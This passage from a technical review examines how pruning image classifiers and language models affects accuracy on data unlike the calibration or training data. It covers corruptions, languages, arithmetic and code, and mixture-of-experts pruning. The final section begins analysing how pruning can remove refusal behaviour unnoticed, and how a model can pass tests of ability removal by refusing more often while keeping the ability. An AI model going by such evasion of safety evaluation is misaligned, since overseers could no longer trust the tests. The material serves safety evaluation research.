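Here $c$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights stay, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\ell$ is the loss on one image $x$ with label $y$, and $\hat\theta$ denotes the weights after retraining. In practice the maximum covers only the networks that the pruning procedure produces, not every possible choice of weights.

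### Pruning, retraining and testing

Liebenwein and colleagues used the usual cycle of pruning and retraining, and repeated the original training schedule each time. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each retraining therefore took 182 passes through the data. Weight pruning deleted the smallest weights anywhere in the network. Filter pruning deleted whole filters, the image-network equivalent of neurons. The margin was 0.5 percentage points of error, and the corruptions had severity 3 out of 5. The table gives prune potential in percent, first on clean images, then averaged over the corruptions, then on the corruption with the lowest value.

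| Network | Parts pruned | Clean | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | weights | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | filters | 86.2 | 75.7 | 36.6 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | filters | 13.7 | 13.5 | 0 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | weights | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0 |

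VGG16 and WRN16-8 look equally prunable on clean images. On corrupted images, VGG16 loses 17 points of prune potential and WRN16-8 only 2, so a tester could not have predicted from the clean results which network could do without the pruned weights. Average losses can also hide a total loss on the worst corruption. Filter-pruned ResNet18 loses little prune potential on average, but it had little to begin with, and it has none on its worst corruption. ResNet101 loses only about 5 points on average and also drops to zero on its worst corruption.

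Random noise had a similar effect. As the noise in the images grew, ResNet20's prune potential fell to zero, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. WRN16-8 was again unaffected. It is wider and shallower than the other networks, and Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that it tolerates the noise because of its width.

A prune potential of zero means that even the lightest pruning tested lowers accuracy by more than half a point. The value is zero whether that loss is 0.6 points or 20, so it can reflect a small loss. For ResNet20, the difference in excess error, averaged over corruptions, reached a little over 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning. These losses are modest for a network with most of its weights removed, though they would matter in a system with a strict error limit.

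Training on corrupted images repaired much of the damage. Each training image received one of eight corruptions at random or stayed clean, and the tests used other corruptions. Weight-pruned ResNet20 had an average prune potential of 84.7% on the new corruptions and 72.6% on the worst of them. However, the new corruptions closely resembled the training ones. For instance, the networks trained on impulse and shot noise, and the test used Gaussian noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses on corruptions of a different kind.

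Filter pruning of ResNet20 did not benefit in the same way. Its average prune potential was 34.4% on unfamiliar corruptions, compared with 55.3% on all corruptions without the special training. One likely reason is that the unpruned network also had the special training. Prune potential is measured relative to that network, so it can fall even if the pruned network has become more accurate.

### What retraining hides

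The pruned networks have fewer weights than the originals and have had much more training on clean images. If the extra training alone made a network more fragile, the results would make the missing weights look responsible. A proper control would put the unpruned network through the same retraining cycles without deleting anything. Liebenwein and colleagues compared their pruned networks with separately trained unpruned ones, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

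They did find that retraining leaves much of the original network's behaviour in place. For each image, they kept only the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original ResNet20. Unless pruned too heavily, the weight-pruned networks could still classify the image confidently from those pixels, but a separately trained network could not. On noisy images, the pruned networks' answers also matched the original's more often than the separate network's did. So a pruned network can behave much like the original and still be less accurate on shifted images.

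Retraining can also hide a deleted weight's importance, because it can adjust the surviving weights to compensate. Prune potential is therefore a poor substitute for $S(D, D')$, the share of components inert on $D$ that matter on $D'$. Dividing ResNet20's fall of 18.2 points by 84.9 gives 21%, and the same calculation gives 17% for VGG16 and 2% for WRN16-8. These percentages are not reliable estimates of the share of apparently spare weights that matter under corruption, because they describe large groups of weights removed together from networks that were then retrained. They indicate how far an engineer can prune, but give little information about any particular weight.

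### Which images and classes change

Hooker and colleagues pruned during training instead of after it, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they tested whether accuracy changed more or less than it did overall. They also looked for images on which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones. They call these images pruning identified exemplars, or PIEs.

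| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant change | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68 | | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights, none pruned | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would pass by chance if compression changed nothing, so the 68 classes at 30% pruning are weak evidence. The last row is a useful baseline because only the numerical precision of the weights changes in it, and there are still about 2,000 PIEs, roughly as many as with light pruning. The 637 classes and 5,136 images at 90% pruning are far above both baselines, and the average loss among classes that got worse was much larger than the average gain among those that improved.

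Many of the affected images are also difficult for the unpruned network, which correctly classified 40% of the PIEs found at 90% pruning, compared with 77% of all test images. In a study with 85 volunteers, 44% of PIEs required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. The volunteers also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of PIEs, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the changed answers therefore reflect faults in the test. For example, if a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one answer to the other hasn't clearly lost an ability.

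*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) includes the retraining control that the older work lacks. It pruned a vision transformer and also fine-tuned it without pruning. Fine-tuning alone changed accuracy on individual classes with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning 70% of the weights added further changes of 5.7 points. Much of the change at that level therefore can't be attributed to the missing weights. At 90% pruning, two different methods damaged largely the same classes (a rank correlation of 0.81), which suggests that some classes depend more on the weights that pruning removes.

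The damage under corruption is also uneven. The 90% pruned ResNet-50's error rises more than the unpruned network's, by an average of 10.1 points under the three kinds of noise and 1.0 under the other nine corruptions. Hooker and colleagues express the same results as a percentage of the unpruned network's accuracy, which makes the losses look larger and more general. On that scale, the loss under frosted-glass blur is 9.8%, although the gap in points is no wider than on clean images. On 7,500 natural photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the relative loss was 60%, but the number of correct answers fell from about 67 to 27.

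### Compressed networks that became more robust

Two years later, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, reported that some compressed networks beat their unpruned counterparts on corrupted images. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with six compression methods, at five levels from 50% to 95%, and repeated every combination five times. The methods fall into three families:

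- Traditional methods prune a network during training or once at the end, with some fine-tuning afterwards. These networks lost robustness, especially at high levels of pruning.
- Rewinding methods train, prune and train again several times. One version returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training. The other keeps the weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each training step is. Both gave moderate gains on clean and corrupted images.
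- Initialisation methods never train the weights. They start with random weights and search for a subset that already works as a classifier. These gave the largest gains under corruption, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

Diffenderfer and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Hooker and colleagues, who used a traditional method and found the same loss that Diffenderfer and colleagues found for traditional methods. The conflict with Liebenwein and colleagues is harder to explain. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the earlier losses came from unsuitable compression methods or from networks that were too small. But Liebenwein and colleagues retrained their weight-pruned networks on the full original schedule without resetting the weights, which is almost exactly the second rewinding method. VGG16 also doesn't seem too small, since it can lose 98% of its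 weights without doing worse on clean images.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measure robustness. Suppose pruning raises a network's accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images and 3 points on blurred ones, but lowers it by 1 point on noisy ones. Averaged over blur and noise, accuracy rises by 1 point, which Diffenderfer and colleagues would count as a gain in robustness. The same network fails the prune potential test on noise because its accuracy there falls by more than half a point. Its excess error also rises by half a point, because accuracy improves more on clean images than on corrupted ones. This can happen in practice, since weight pruning lowered VGG16's error on clean images by about 1 point. The two teams also used different networks, and neither reports enough to show whether the measures explain the whole disagreement.

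Extra training could account for some of the gains, since a network that goes through ten rewinding cycles gets roughly eleven times as much training as the unpruned baseline. But it can't explain all of them, because the initialisation methods gain the most without training any weights.

For judging whether a part is inert, the more important point is that the two sides address different questions. Diffenderfer and colleagues show that small, robust networks exist and that one can find them. An initialisation method doesn't start from a trained network, so its success can't show that a trained network's weights are idle. These results are encouraging for an engineer who wants a compact classifier and is free to train it again, but they offer little support for the claim that nothing was lost when weights were deleted from a finished model.

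### Later tests of the same question

Recent work has not settled whether pruned networks are more robust in general. *SAFE* (2025) compared two ways of training sparse networks and found that its own method, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, gave better accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. This supports the view that robustness depends on the training method.

*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) compared lottery tickets, the sparse networks that rewinding produces, with unpruned networks matched for accuracy on clean images. In several settings the lottery tickets were less accurate on corrupted images. Diffenderfer and colleagues, by contrast, found gains for this family of methods.

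Kim also asked what happens when a sparse network replaces the original in a working system. Many systems accept a classifier's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise send the image to a person. Kim set the threshold so that the original network would send about 10% of images for review, then swapped in a lottery ticket without changing the threshold. Where the accuracy gap was small, between 7% and 10% of all images switched between being accepted and being reviewed. If the total number of reviews stayed the same, between a third and a half of the images previously sent for review would now be accepted without it.

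Accuracy tests can't rule out changes in review decisions. Kim proves that two networks can give the same answer to every image and still differ on any chosen share of these decisions, because confidence can cross the review threshold while the answer stays the same. Kim also warns against blaming sparsity for all the changes. A second unpruned network, trained separately, would probably change some decisions too.

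### Removing blocks without retraining

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* avoids the retraining problem by leaving all the weights unchanged. The study's smallest model has twelve blocks that pass information between regions of an image. Six use attention and six use Mamba, which scans the image in sequence. The experimenters applied mean ablation to one block at a time, using averages from clean images. For the size-matched control, they shuffled the disturbance that ablation causes so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

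The first column below gives the accuracy lost on clean images, in percentage points, when a block is removed. The other columns give the loss from removal minus the loss from the control under four corruptions, so a positive number means removal did more harm.

| Block | Clean loss | Contrast | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2B0 (Mamba) | 0.28 | −0.14 | −0.75 | +4.07 | −1.11 |
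| L2B2 (Mamba) | 0.10 | −0.14 | +0.12 | +0.81 | +0.12 |
| L2B3 (Mamba) | 0.12 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.87 | −0.24 |
| L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 | −0.21 | −1.53 | −4.02 | −0.99 |
| L3B2 (attention) | 0.33 | −0.04 | +0.54 | +0.25 | +0.54 |
| average of all twelve | 0.34 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.24 | −0.21 |

L2B0 looks nearly useless on clean images but has the largest positive number under Gaussian noise. L2B4 has the opposite pattern under noise. Its negative numbers mean that a random disturbance at the same place does more damage than removing the block, though removal can still do damage. Averaging over all twelve blocks hides most of these effects because they nearly cancel.

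The choice of filler may also hide some effects. The experimenters used averages from clean images even when the test images were corrupted. In a separate test with larger images, the mean difference between removal and control was 0.23 points with averages taken at the new size, but it disappeared with averages taken at the original size.

These results come closer to measuring $S(D, D')$ than the pruning experiments do, because they test one component at a time in an unchanged network. With a margin of 0.5 points, ten of the twelve blocks are inert on clean images. The total loss under corruption is the control's loss plus the number in the table, but the study doesn't report the control's loss. If the control never improves accuracy, any block with a number above 0.5 must exceed the margin. Under Gaussian noise, L2B0, L2B2 and L2B3 do, so $S$ is at least 0.3. The same reasoning gives at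 least 0.1 for JPEG compression and blur, though that depends on L3B2, whose 0.54 is too close to the margin to rely on. It gives no useful bound for contrast corruption. The true shares could be much higher, because the calculation leaves out the control's loss.

Twelve blocks in one model are a small sample, and testing them one at a time misses functions they share. On clean images, the losses from removing the six attention blocks individually add up to 3.0 points, while the loss from removing all six together is 20.6 points.

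## Pruned language models on tasks outside the calibration text

People use language models to answer exam questions, solve arithmetic problems, write code and do much else, in many languages. Testers therefore have a harder time listing the ways the inputs might change than they do with an image classifier, which does one job. Whoever prunes a language model usually scores its parts on a few dozen to a few thousand passages of text, and parts that look unimportant on those passages may matter for some other task.

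### How the calibration text decides what goes

Many methods that prune individual weights try to preserve each layer's output on the calibration text. Let $W$ be a layer's weights, $X$ the inputs it receives on that text, and $M$ a grid of zeros and ones that marks which weights stay. For a given number of deletions, the method looks for the $M$ that minimises

$$\lVert WX - (M \odot W)X \rVert^2.$$

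Wanda's score is a quick approximation to this. SparseGPT, another common method, also takes the overlap between inputs into account. Kurz, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning* (2026), give its score as

$$\frac{w_{ij}^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H = XX^{\top}.$$

Dividing by $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ is the same as multiplying by the sum of squares of the part of input $j$ that the other inputs can't predict. A weight therefore scores low if its input is weak on the calibration text, or if other inputs carry the same information there. After each deletion, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

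Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and the inputs are almost always equal in the calibration text. SparseGPT can delete the first weight and raise the second to about 2, which hardly changes the output on that text. But on other text the first input may be 1 and the second 0, in which case the original unit outputs 1 and the pruned unit outputs 0.

### Small weights and harder tasks

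Magnitude pruning doesn't use calibration text, so it deletes the same weights whatever the task. Any difference between tasks then comes from how much each one relies on those weights. Yin and colleagues mainly used this method in their 2023 Junk DNA study. They tested Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering more than 50 academic subjects. Removing the smallest 14% of the model's weights didn't lower its score when the prompt contained five worked examples, but did when the prompt contained none. The questions were the same in both cases, so whether those weights looked inert depended on the prompt.

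Yin and colleagues also made tasks harder by offering four possible answers instead of two, surrounding the answer to a question with more text, or choosing tasks on which the model was further behind people. In each case, the same pruning reduced performance more on the harder tasks. Wanda and SparseGPT showed the same pattern, and their advantage over magnitude pruning was larger on easy tasks than on hard ones. A test of only easy tasks would therefore overstate how much these methods improve on magnitude pruning.

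The result for the number of answers is partly an effect of the arithmetic, because Yin and colleagues express each loss as a share of the unpruned score. Suppose a model gets 70% of two-answer questions and 45% of four-answer questions right, and pruning reduces it to guessing on both. Its accuracy falls by 20 points in each case, but that is 29% of its score on the two-answer questions and 44% on the four-answer ones. The comparison between prompts with and without examples is more convincing, since guessing gives the same score in both.

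To find out whether fine-tuning could repair the damage, Yin and colleagues turned to RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and fine-tuned it in four ways:

- with all its weights free to change;
- with the small weights frozen at their original values;
- with the small weights deleted;
- with the small weights deleted but free to grow back.

The two versions that kept the original small weights did best. Letting deleted weights grow back didn't close the gap, so the model needed the values it had already learned, not just the extra capacity. The small weights were useful even when fine-tuning didn't change them. Yin and colleagues could freeze 90% of the weights on three easier tasks, and up to 70% on three harder ones, without losing performance.

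Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they tested only fine-tuning on one task at a time, with data that contain little of the text RoBERTa originally learned from. Liebenwein and colleagues retrained their pruned image classifiers on the full original data, which is a much stronger repair. The Junk DNA results don't rule out that similar retraining would restore a language model.

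### Calibration in seven languages

Kurz and colleagues removed half of the weights from Llama 3 and Aya 23, two families of multilingual models, and varied the calibration text across seven languages. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3 8B after pruning with SparseGPT, for four of the languages.

| Calibration text | English | Arabic | Swahili | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 10.2 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
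| English | 14.9 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 32.4 |
| Arabic | 16.5 | 19.1 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Swahili | 16.4 | 29.2 | 16.1 | 34.7 |
| Chinese | 16.4 | 34.4 | 33.5 | 22.3 |

The pruned model does best in each language when the calibration text is in that language. Calibrating in another language does little harm to its English, but calibrating in English nearly triples its perplexity in Swahili and Arabic. Someone who calibrated and tested only in English would see perplexity rise from 10.2 to 14.9 and have no sign of the much larger damage in those two languages.

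Task scores depended less predictably on the calibration language. Calibrating in the language of the test gave the best score in 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8% for Aya 23. If the choice among the seven languages made no difference, the matching language would score best about one time in seven, so matching does help, but not reliably. For example, on the English version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 38.5% after SparseGPT calibration in English and 48.2% after calibration in Russian.

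The unpruned model scored only 31.4% on the same English questions. Deleting half of the model's weights almost certainly did not add to its knowledge, so these scores probably also reflect how readily the model answers in the expected format. The scores are therefore a poor measure of which abilities survived.

The results are clearer on questions without answer options. Kurz and colleagues gave the models factual questions to answer from memory and scored the answers by how well their words matched the correct ones. Llama 3 8B scored 38.6 on the English questions before pruning. After pruning with SparseGPT, it scored 22.4 with English calibration text and between 20.3 and 21.3 with the other six languages. Pruning lowered the score by at least 16 points, while the choice of calibration language changed it by only about 2.

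To explain this, Kurz and colleagues split the model's internal activity into a part that differs between languages and a part that all languages share. Calibrating in the target language reduced damage to the language-specific part. Damage to the shared part was greatest in the middle layers and about the same whatever the calibration language. They conclude that calibrating in the target language preserves fluency more than knowledge or reasoning. This fits the quiz results, but the evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether repairing the shared part would restore the correct answers.

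The calibration text also affected the list of deleted weights more in some matrices than in others. In the first layer, SparseGPT deleted almost the same weights from three of the four attention matrices whether the calibration text was in German, English or Chinese. The overlap, which is the number of deletions two lists share divided by the number on either list, was above 95%. Two lists that each contained a random half of the weights would overlap by a third. The fourth matrix, which produces the attention output, varied more, even between two samples of the same language, so whether SparseGPT deletes a weight there depends partly on which passages the sample happens to contain.

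### Layers that do harm on unfamiliar tasks

So far, pruning has mostly done more damage on tasks unlike those where it looked harmless. *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, in which removing whole layers improved models on shifted data but never on the kind of data they were trained to handle.

Naim, Sharma and Asher introduced TALE, a method for pruning language models, in *TELL-TALE* (2025). At each step, TALE deletes the layer whose removal most improves the model's score on validation data from a chosen task. It stops when no deletion improves the score, and it doesn't retrain the model.

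In their cleanest test, they trained a 12-layer transformer to continue straight lines, $f(x) = ax + b$, from a few example points, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. On lines from that range, TALE could not remove any layer without increasing the error. On lines with $a$ and $b$ between −2 and 2, removing layers with TALE cut the mean squared error by 15%, from 0.0405 to 0.0344. But on the original range, the same pruning raised the error from 0.000008 to 0.0118.

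Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models on mathematics. They treated MATH500, a set of competition problems, as the familiar task.

| Model | Test | Full model (%) | After TALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 87.5 | 87.5 (no layer removed) |
| | MMLU mathematics | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MATH500 | 94.0 | 94.0 (no layer removed) |
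| | MMLU mathematics | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| | BoolQ | 93.0 | 94.0 |

"Shifted" is a loose term here, since one of the shifted tests is also about mathematics. Some of the gain may come from undoing damage that the fine-tuning did to the model's other abilities.

They attribute this to some layers amplifying whatever is unusual about an unfamiliar input. In the fine-tuned Llama, they measured the distance between the last token's internal state and those of earlier tokens. After layer 14, these distances were larger on MMLU than on MATH500, and removing five layers brought them closer to the MATH500 values. In a linear approximation of one layer, the size of the internal state typically grew by a factor of 1.2 on mathematics questions and 8.5 on questions about religion. When they trained the small network on coefficients between 1 and 2 and tested it on the range from −1 to 1, pruning increased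 the distances, again towards those on familiar data, so removing layers doesn't help merely by shrinking the signal.

To test whether the distortion causes the errors, they left layer 23 in place and added a step that approximately undid its effect. On high-school mathematics questions, the full model scored 36.0%, the model without layer 23 scored 37.8%, and the model with the added step scored 37.5%. This is what their explanation predicts, but the test has only 270 questions, so the improvement is only about five more correct answers.

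TAPIOCA conflicts less with the earlier results than it first appears to, because TALE chose its layers using data from the shifted task. For TALE, MMLU was the familiar distribution and MATH500 the unfamiliar one. Deleting any single layer lowered the fine-tuned Llama's accuracy on MATH500. If any drop in accuracy counts, every layer that looked inert or harmful on MMLU mattered on MATH500, so $S(D, D')$ is 1 from MMLU to MATH500. Yin and colleagues deleted weights without regard to the task, and their models' performance fell most on the tasks that needed those weights.

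### Experts that receive little of the calibration text

Idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model are easy to find by counting how often the router picks each one, but relying on counts alone is risky. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing the least-used half of the experts would delete 832 of them. One of these creates very large signals inside the model, and the model collapses without it. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) had to keep that expert and delete the other 831 to get usable results.

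Most of their experiments use an existing method called MoNE, which scores each expert by multiplying how often the router selects it by how much its output varies. MoNE replaces each deleted expert with a constant, the expert's average output on the calibration text. This is permanent mean ablation, which is why the score includes variation.

Ali and colleagues used MoNE to delete a quarter of the experts in three models, with 1,000 passages of general text for calibration. They tested the models on nine multiple-choice tasks and on GSM8K, school mathematics problems that require a written solution. They repeated the pruning with GSM8K training problems as the calibration text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

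| Model | Multiple choice, full | Multiple choice, pruned on general text | GSM8K, full | GSM8K, pruned on general text | GSM8K, pruned on GSM8K text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8 | 61.2 | 45.5 | 2.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 24.6 | 37.8 |
| Moonlight | 71.5 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 32.6 | 73.8 |

When calibrated on general text, the pruned models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and 0% to 17% of their scores on two sets of programming exercises.

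The multiple-choice results overstate how well the pruned models perform, since guessing alone would score about 40.5%. OLMoE kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy, DeepSeek-V2-Lite 93% and Moonlight 91%. GSM8K is also more sensitive to errors, because a model has to get a whole series of steps right to solve a written problem, whereas in multiple choice it only has to rate the right answer above the others. If pruning lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%, the chance of getting ten steps right would fall from 90% to 35%.

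Slight damage everywhere, rather than the loss of experts particularly important for mathematics, could therefore explain part of the collapse on GSM8K, but it can't explain all of it. The last column of the table shows that the models lost nothing on GSM8K when GSM8K problems guided the choice of which experts to remove, even though the same number were removed.

The pruned models often failed completely on code. On one set of 500 short Python exercises, OLMoE and Moonlight solved 21% and 52% before pruning and at most 1.2% after. The pruned Moonlight with constants wrote no valid Python programs, whereas most of the full model's failures were wrong answers. Ali and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues on the pruning method REAP, which found that a model has to be calibrated on code to keep its ability to write it.

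### How far the choice of experts moves

Ali and colleagues also compared the lists of experts that MoNE deleted after calibration on different text. When MoNE deleted half of the experts, the lists from two separate samples of general text overlapped by 94% to 96%. The lists from general text and GSM8K overlapped by only 65% to 70%, where chance would give 50%. The GSM8K sample was smaller, so they repeated the comparison with equal amounts of text. Switching from general text to GSM8K still changed the list 4 to 9 times as much as drawing a new sample of general text. They suggest that GSM8K tokens go to fewer experts, and that MoNE then deletes the idle ones.

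As with Wanda's ranking of rows, the stability of the choice did not show that it was a good one. For OLMoE, 93.6% of deletions were the same with either sample of general text, yet a model pruned this way could no longer do arithmetic.

The clearest comparison uses OLMoE with half of its experts deleted and not replaced by constants, so the router sends each token to the best remaining experts. When general text was used to choose which experts to delete, the model scored 0.68% on GSM8K. When GSM8K text was used, it scored 44.28%, close to the full model's 45.49%. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so each version lost 512, and about 178 of the experts deleted from the first version were kept in the second. Restoring those 178 and deleting the same number of others recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

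This is strong evidence that experts that look unimportant on general text can, as a group, carry an ability the text doesn't test. It doesn't show how many of the 178 mattered individually. The other deleted experts weren't useless either, because the model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.8% to 54.0%.

Even two collections of general text can give very different results. Ali and colleagues calibrated DeepSeek-V2-Lite on text from Zyda-2, their usual source, and on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. MoNE deleted half of the experts each time, and 86% of the deleted experts were the same. Yet the model scored 41% on MMLU with Zyda-2 and 23% with C4, which is no better than guessing. The constants that replaced the deleted experts also came from different text, so the choice of experts alone may not explain the gap.

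### Damage from rescaling the router

Some of the harm that researchers attribute to missing experts comes from how they adjust the router. The router chooses experts by score and multiplies each chosen expert's output by a number called its gate. In some models the gates are the raw scores, while in others the router first rescales the chosen scores to add up to 1 (renormalisation).

Suppose a router with raw gates scores four experts at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and uses the top two, so the gates are 0.4 and 0.3. If someone deletes the first expert, the router picks the second and third. It can keep their original gates of 0.3 and 0.2, or it can recompute the scores over the three remaining experts, which divides them by 0.6 and gives gates of 0.5 and 0.33. Recomputing makes the second expert contribute two-thirds more than it did in training, even for the same token.

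Ali and colleagues compared rescaled gates with raw ones after deleting the same experts. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with raw gates, and rescaling lowered their multiple-choice accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points. With a quarter of its experts deleted, OLMoE lost 8.6 points with rescaled gates and 4.1 with raw gates, so about half of the loss that seemed to come from deleting experts came from rescaling. With half of its experts deleted, DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost 10.6 points with rescaled gates and 6.0 with raw gates.

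Two other models, Moonlight and Granite, were trained with renormalised gates and gave the opposite result. With half of the experts deleted, Moonlight did 1.7 points better with renormalisation than without it, and Granite did 2.1 points better. All four models did best when the router treated the gates as it had in training.

However, rescaling can't explain the collapse on GSM8K. MoNE replaces pruned experts with constants and leaves the router unchanged, yet OLMoE scored only 2.4% with this method after losing a quarter of its experts in pruning calibrated on general text. When Ali and colleagues instead sent its tokens to the remaining experts with the original gates, it scored 2.7%. The choice of method mattered more for Moonlight, which scored 32.6% with constants and 42.8% with its tokens sent to other experts. But the full Moonlight model scored 73.8%, so most of the loss remained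 even with the better method.

### Better results on other models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, report that Qwen3-30B-A3B can lose half of its experts and keep 93.3% of its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks. Their method rebuilds each layer by adding one expert at a time. Let $V_e$ be what expert $e$ contributes to the layer's output on the calibration text, and $R$ the part of the output that the experts chosen so far don't account for. Adding $e$ reduces the squared error by

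$$\Delta_e = 2\langle R, V_e \rangle - \lVert V_e \rVert^2,$$

where $\langle R, V_e \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The method picks the expert with the largest $\Delta_e$ and then recomputes $R$, so an expert's importance depends on which others are already in place. An expert that receives no calibration tokens has $V_e = 0$ and a gain of zero. The method adds it only when every remaining candidate would make the match no better.

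Li and colleagues also tested this model on GSM8K and compared their method with others that delete or merge experts. The table gives the results with half the experts gone.

| Method | Six multiple-choice tasks (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 64.0 | 89.1 |
| OMP-MoE | 59.7 | 53.1 |
| MoNE | 54.7 | 21.0 |
| NAEE | 51.5 | 23.6 |
| HC-SMoE (merges experts) | 51.3 | 0.7 |
| DiEP | 46.9 | 0.7 |

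Every method reduced the model's GSM8K score by a larger share than its multiple-choice accuracy. NAEE and HC-SMoE have almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, but one still solves nearly a quarter of the GSM8K problems and the other almost none. The effect also varied across the six tasks in the average. With OMP-MoE, the model answered as many hard science questions as before, but its MMLU score fell from 77.8% to 60.5%.

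The most favourable results come from Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by keeping the experts that best reproduced each layer's output. They report that the pruned model can match the full model with about half of the experts deleted. More calibration text did not consistently improve the results. English calibration text worked well for tests in seven languages under moderate pruning, but the scores fell faster under heavy pruning.

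They also compared three sources of calibration text: C4, competition mathematics problems, and a private collection covering many subjects. The full model scored 36.5% on MathQA, a test of mathematical word problems, and 56.3% on MMLU. After pruning it scored:

- 38.9% and 61.7% with C4;
- 40.8% and 58.5% with mathematics problems;
- 40.5% and 61.1% with the private collection.

### What reconciles the expert studies

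The studies agree that, beyond a small sample, more calibration text of the same kind adds little. Li and colleagues got their best results with 64 passages from one source and 128 from another. Ali and colleagues found that cutting their general text from 1,000 passages to about 300 changed less than 5% of the deletions when MoNE removed half of the experts. A larger sample mostly repeats the evidence about which experts that kind of text uses, and provides none about which experts other kinds would use.

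Salim and colleagues and Ali and colleagues disagree about how much the subject of the calibration text matters, mainly because they used different tests. Salim and colleagues compared sources of text using MathQA and MMLU, which are both multiple-choice tests. Ali and colleagues also found small losses on multiple choice after removing a quarter of the experts, and saw performance collapse only when the models had to write out solutions or code. The choice of text still made a visible difference on MathQA and MMLU, as mathematics problems gave the best MathQA score and the worst MMLU score of the three sources.

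The two studies also had different aims. Salim and colleagues wanted a model that does reasonably well at everything, for which broad text is a sensible choice. Ali and colleagues also asked what happens to one particular ability, and they see no contradiction between the two results. Their general text was the broad kind that Salim and colleagues recommend, and pruning with it destroyed OLMoE's arithmetic.

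The findings on language are also compatible. Kurz and colleagues found large effects on perplexity and much less predictable effects on task performance. Salim and colleagues measured only task performance, and English calibration held up until they deleted many experts. A model can therefore pass their multilingual tests and still be worse than before at predicting ordinary text in Arabic or Swahili, although nobody has checked this for gpt-oss-20b.

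Pruning also harms some models more than others. When the same method, calibrated on the same general text, removed a quarter of each model's experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept 65% of its GSM8K score and OLMoE kept 5%. So a good result for gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3 is weak evidence about any other model.

Salim and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Salim and colleagues took their pruning procedure from the work that introduced NAEE, and Li and colleagues ran NAEE on the same model. The full model's MMLU score was almost the same in both studies, at 56.3% and 56.6%. Li and colleagues found that NAEE lowered it to 54.7% with a quarter of the experts removed and to 36.7% with half removed, while Salim and colleagues report gains under light pruning and no loss at about half. The studies differed in calibration text and test details, and the reports don't show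 which difference is responsible. Until someone resolves this conflict, the claim that half of gpt-oss-20b's experts are dispensable is doubtful even for multiple-choice questions.

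## Checking a claim that pruning made a model safe

A pruned model can do well on exam questions and arithmetic problems after losing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because those tests contain no such requests. Developers make two claims about pruning and safety. The first is that ordinary compression, meant only to make a model smaller, left its safety intact. This is false if the deleted parts helped produce refusals. The second is that targeted pruning removed a harmful ability. This is false if the remaining parts can still produce harmful answers once something stops the model from refusing. A model can pass many tests of the second claim by refusing more often, even if it hasn't lost the ability.

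### Refusals depend on a small share of the weights

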